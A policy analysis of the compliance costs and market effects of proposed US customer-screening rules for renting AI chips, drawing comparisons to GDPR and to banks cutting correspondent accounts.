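Staffing costs illustrate Heim and colleagues' worry about small firms. A duty that required four compliance employees, at $150,000 each, would cost a seller $600,000 a year. For a neocloud with 2,048 H100s and $29 million in revenue, that is about a quarter of operating profit at McKinsey's margin. For CoreWeave, it is about 0.01% of 2025 revenue.

Privacy law provides evidence that rules can concentrate a market. The economists Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% just after the EU's GDPR took effect in 2018, while the vendor market became 17% more concentrated. Websites chose vendors they considered safe, and Google gained share. Cloud customers might do the same, although the chip shortage gives them less freedom to drop small sellers.

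The costs could be lower than in this example, because a neocloud with 50 corporate customers does not need four people to check them. An exemption for small rentals, a standard form and a public tool for looking up owners would reduce the cost further. Some cost would remain, because someone still has to answer the regulator, and a small firm cannot spread that person's salary over thousands of customers.

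Delay can hurt a seller even when the answer is yes, because a customer may leave during a three-month wait. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supports safeguards against smugglers but worries about "vilifying an entire region".

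### Losing customers to other suppliers

Foreign customers may also move to companies the law doesn't cover. This was a strong objection to the 2024 IaaS proposal, which applied to American companies but not their foreign competitors. It is weaker against RASA, because the House text applies to the chips wherever they are. A customer who moved from an American neocloud to a Norwegian one would still be using hardware under US jurisdiction.

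The customer could escape only by finding chips outside American control, such as Huawei's. That would hurt Nvidia and could help Chinese chipmakers improve, but the law is meant to stop some sales to restricted customers. The more serious risk is that lawful customers in Germany or Brazil begin to doubt they can depend on American chips, since the House text would let BIS restrict a foreign person from any country. Congress could reduce that risk by naming the countries of concern, as S. 3519 does, and covering subsidiaries based on where their ultimate parent is located.

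### What happened when banks checked customers

Large banks hold accounts for smaller foreign banks, which use them to make international payments. After HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion in 2012 over money-laundering and sanctions failures, many large banks decided that some of these correspondent accounts were not worth the risk. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 75% of large international banks reported a decline in these relationships. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose.

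Banks cut off whole classes of client, whether or not individual clients had done anything wrong. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, on which many Somali families depended. Dahabshiil got a court order that temporarily kept its account open. These decisions made commercial sense because a small client brought in modest fees but could expose the bank to an enormous fine.

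A neocloud with a few large customers is in a different position from a large bank, because refusing one customer could leave much of its hardware idle. The chip supplier is more like the bank, since losing a small Malaysian neocloud would barely affect its revenue. Blanket refusals are therefore most likely to come from suppliers, and some already refuse neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese firms. A marketplace could also act like a bank by blocking every account from a particular country instead of checking thousands of small ones.

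Refusing a customer can also do less harm in compute than in banking. A company can often rent from another seller or wait, while a family that cannot receive money from abroad may have no substitute. A compute seller can also start with a small rental and end it if the customer's answers prove false, whereas a bank cannot easily recall a completed payment. Sellers therefore have less reason than banks to refuse a doubtful customer outright, provided the law does not punish them for a rental they ended promptly.

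In 2016, American bank regulators responded to the closures by stating that banks had no general duty to check the customers of the foreign banks they served. A compute law cannot simply copy that answer, because the customer's customer may be the company training the model. It can require sellers to check their customers' customers only for resales above a stated size, and make the penalty proportionate to the rental. It can also entitle a small seller to a ruling on a doubtful customer within, say, ten working days, so that refusing the customer is not the only safe choice.
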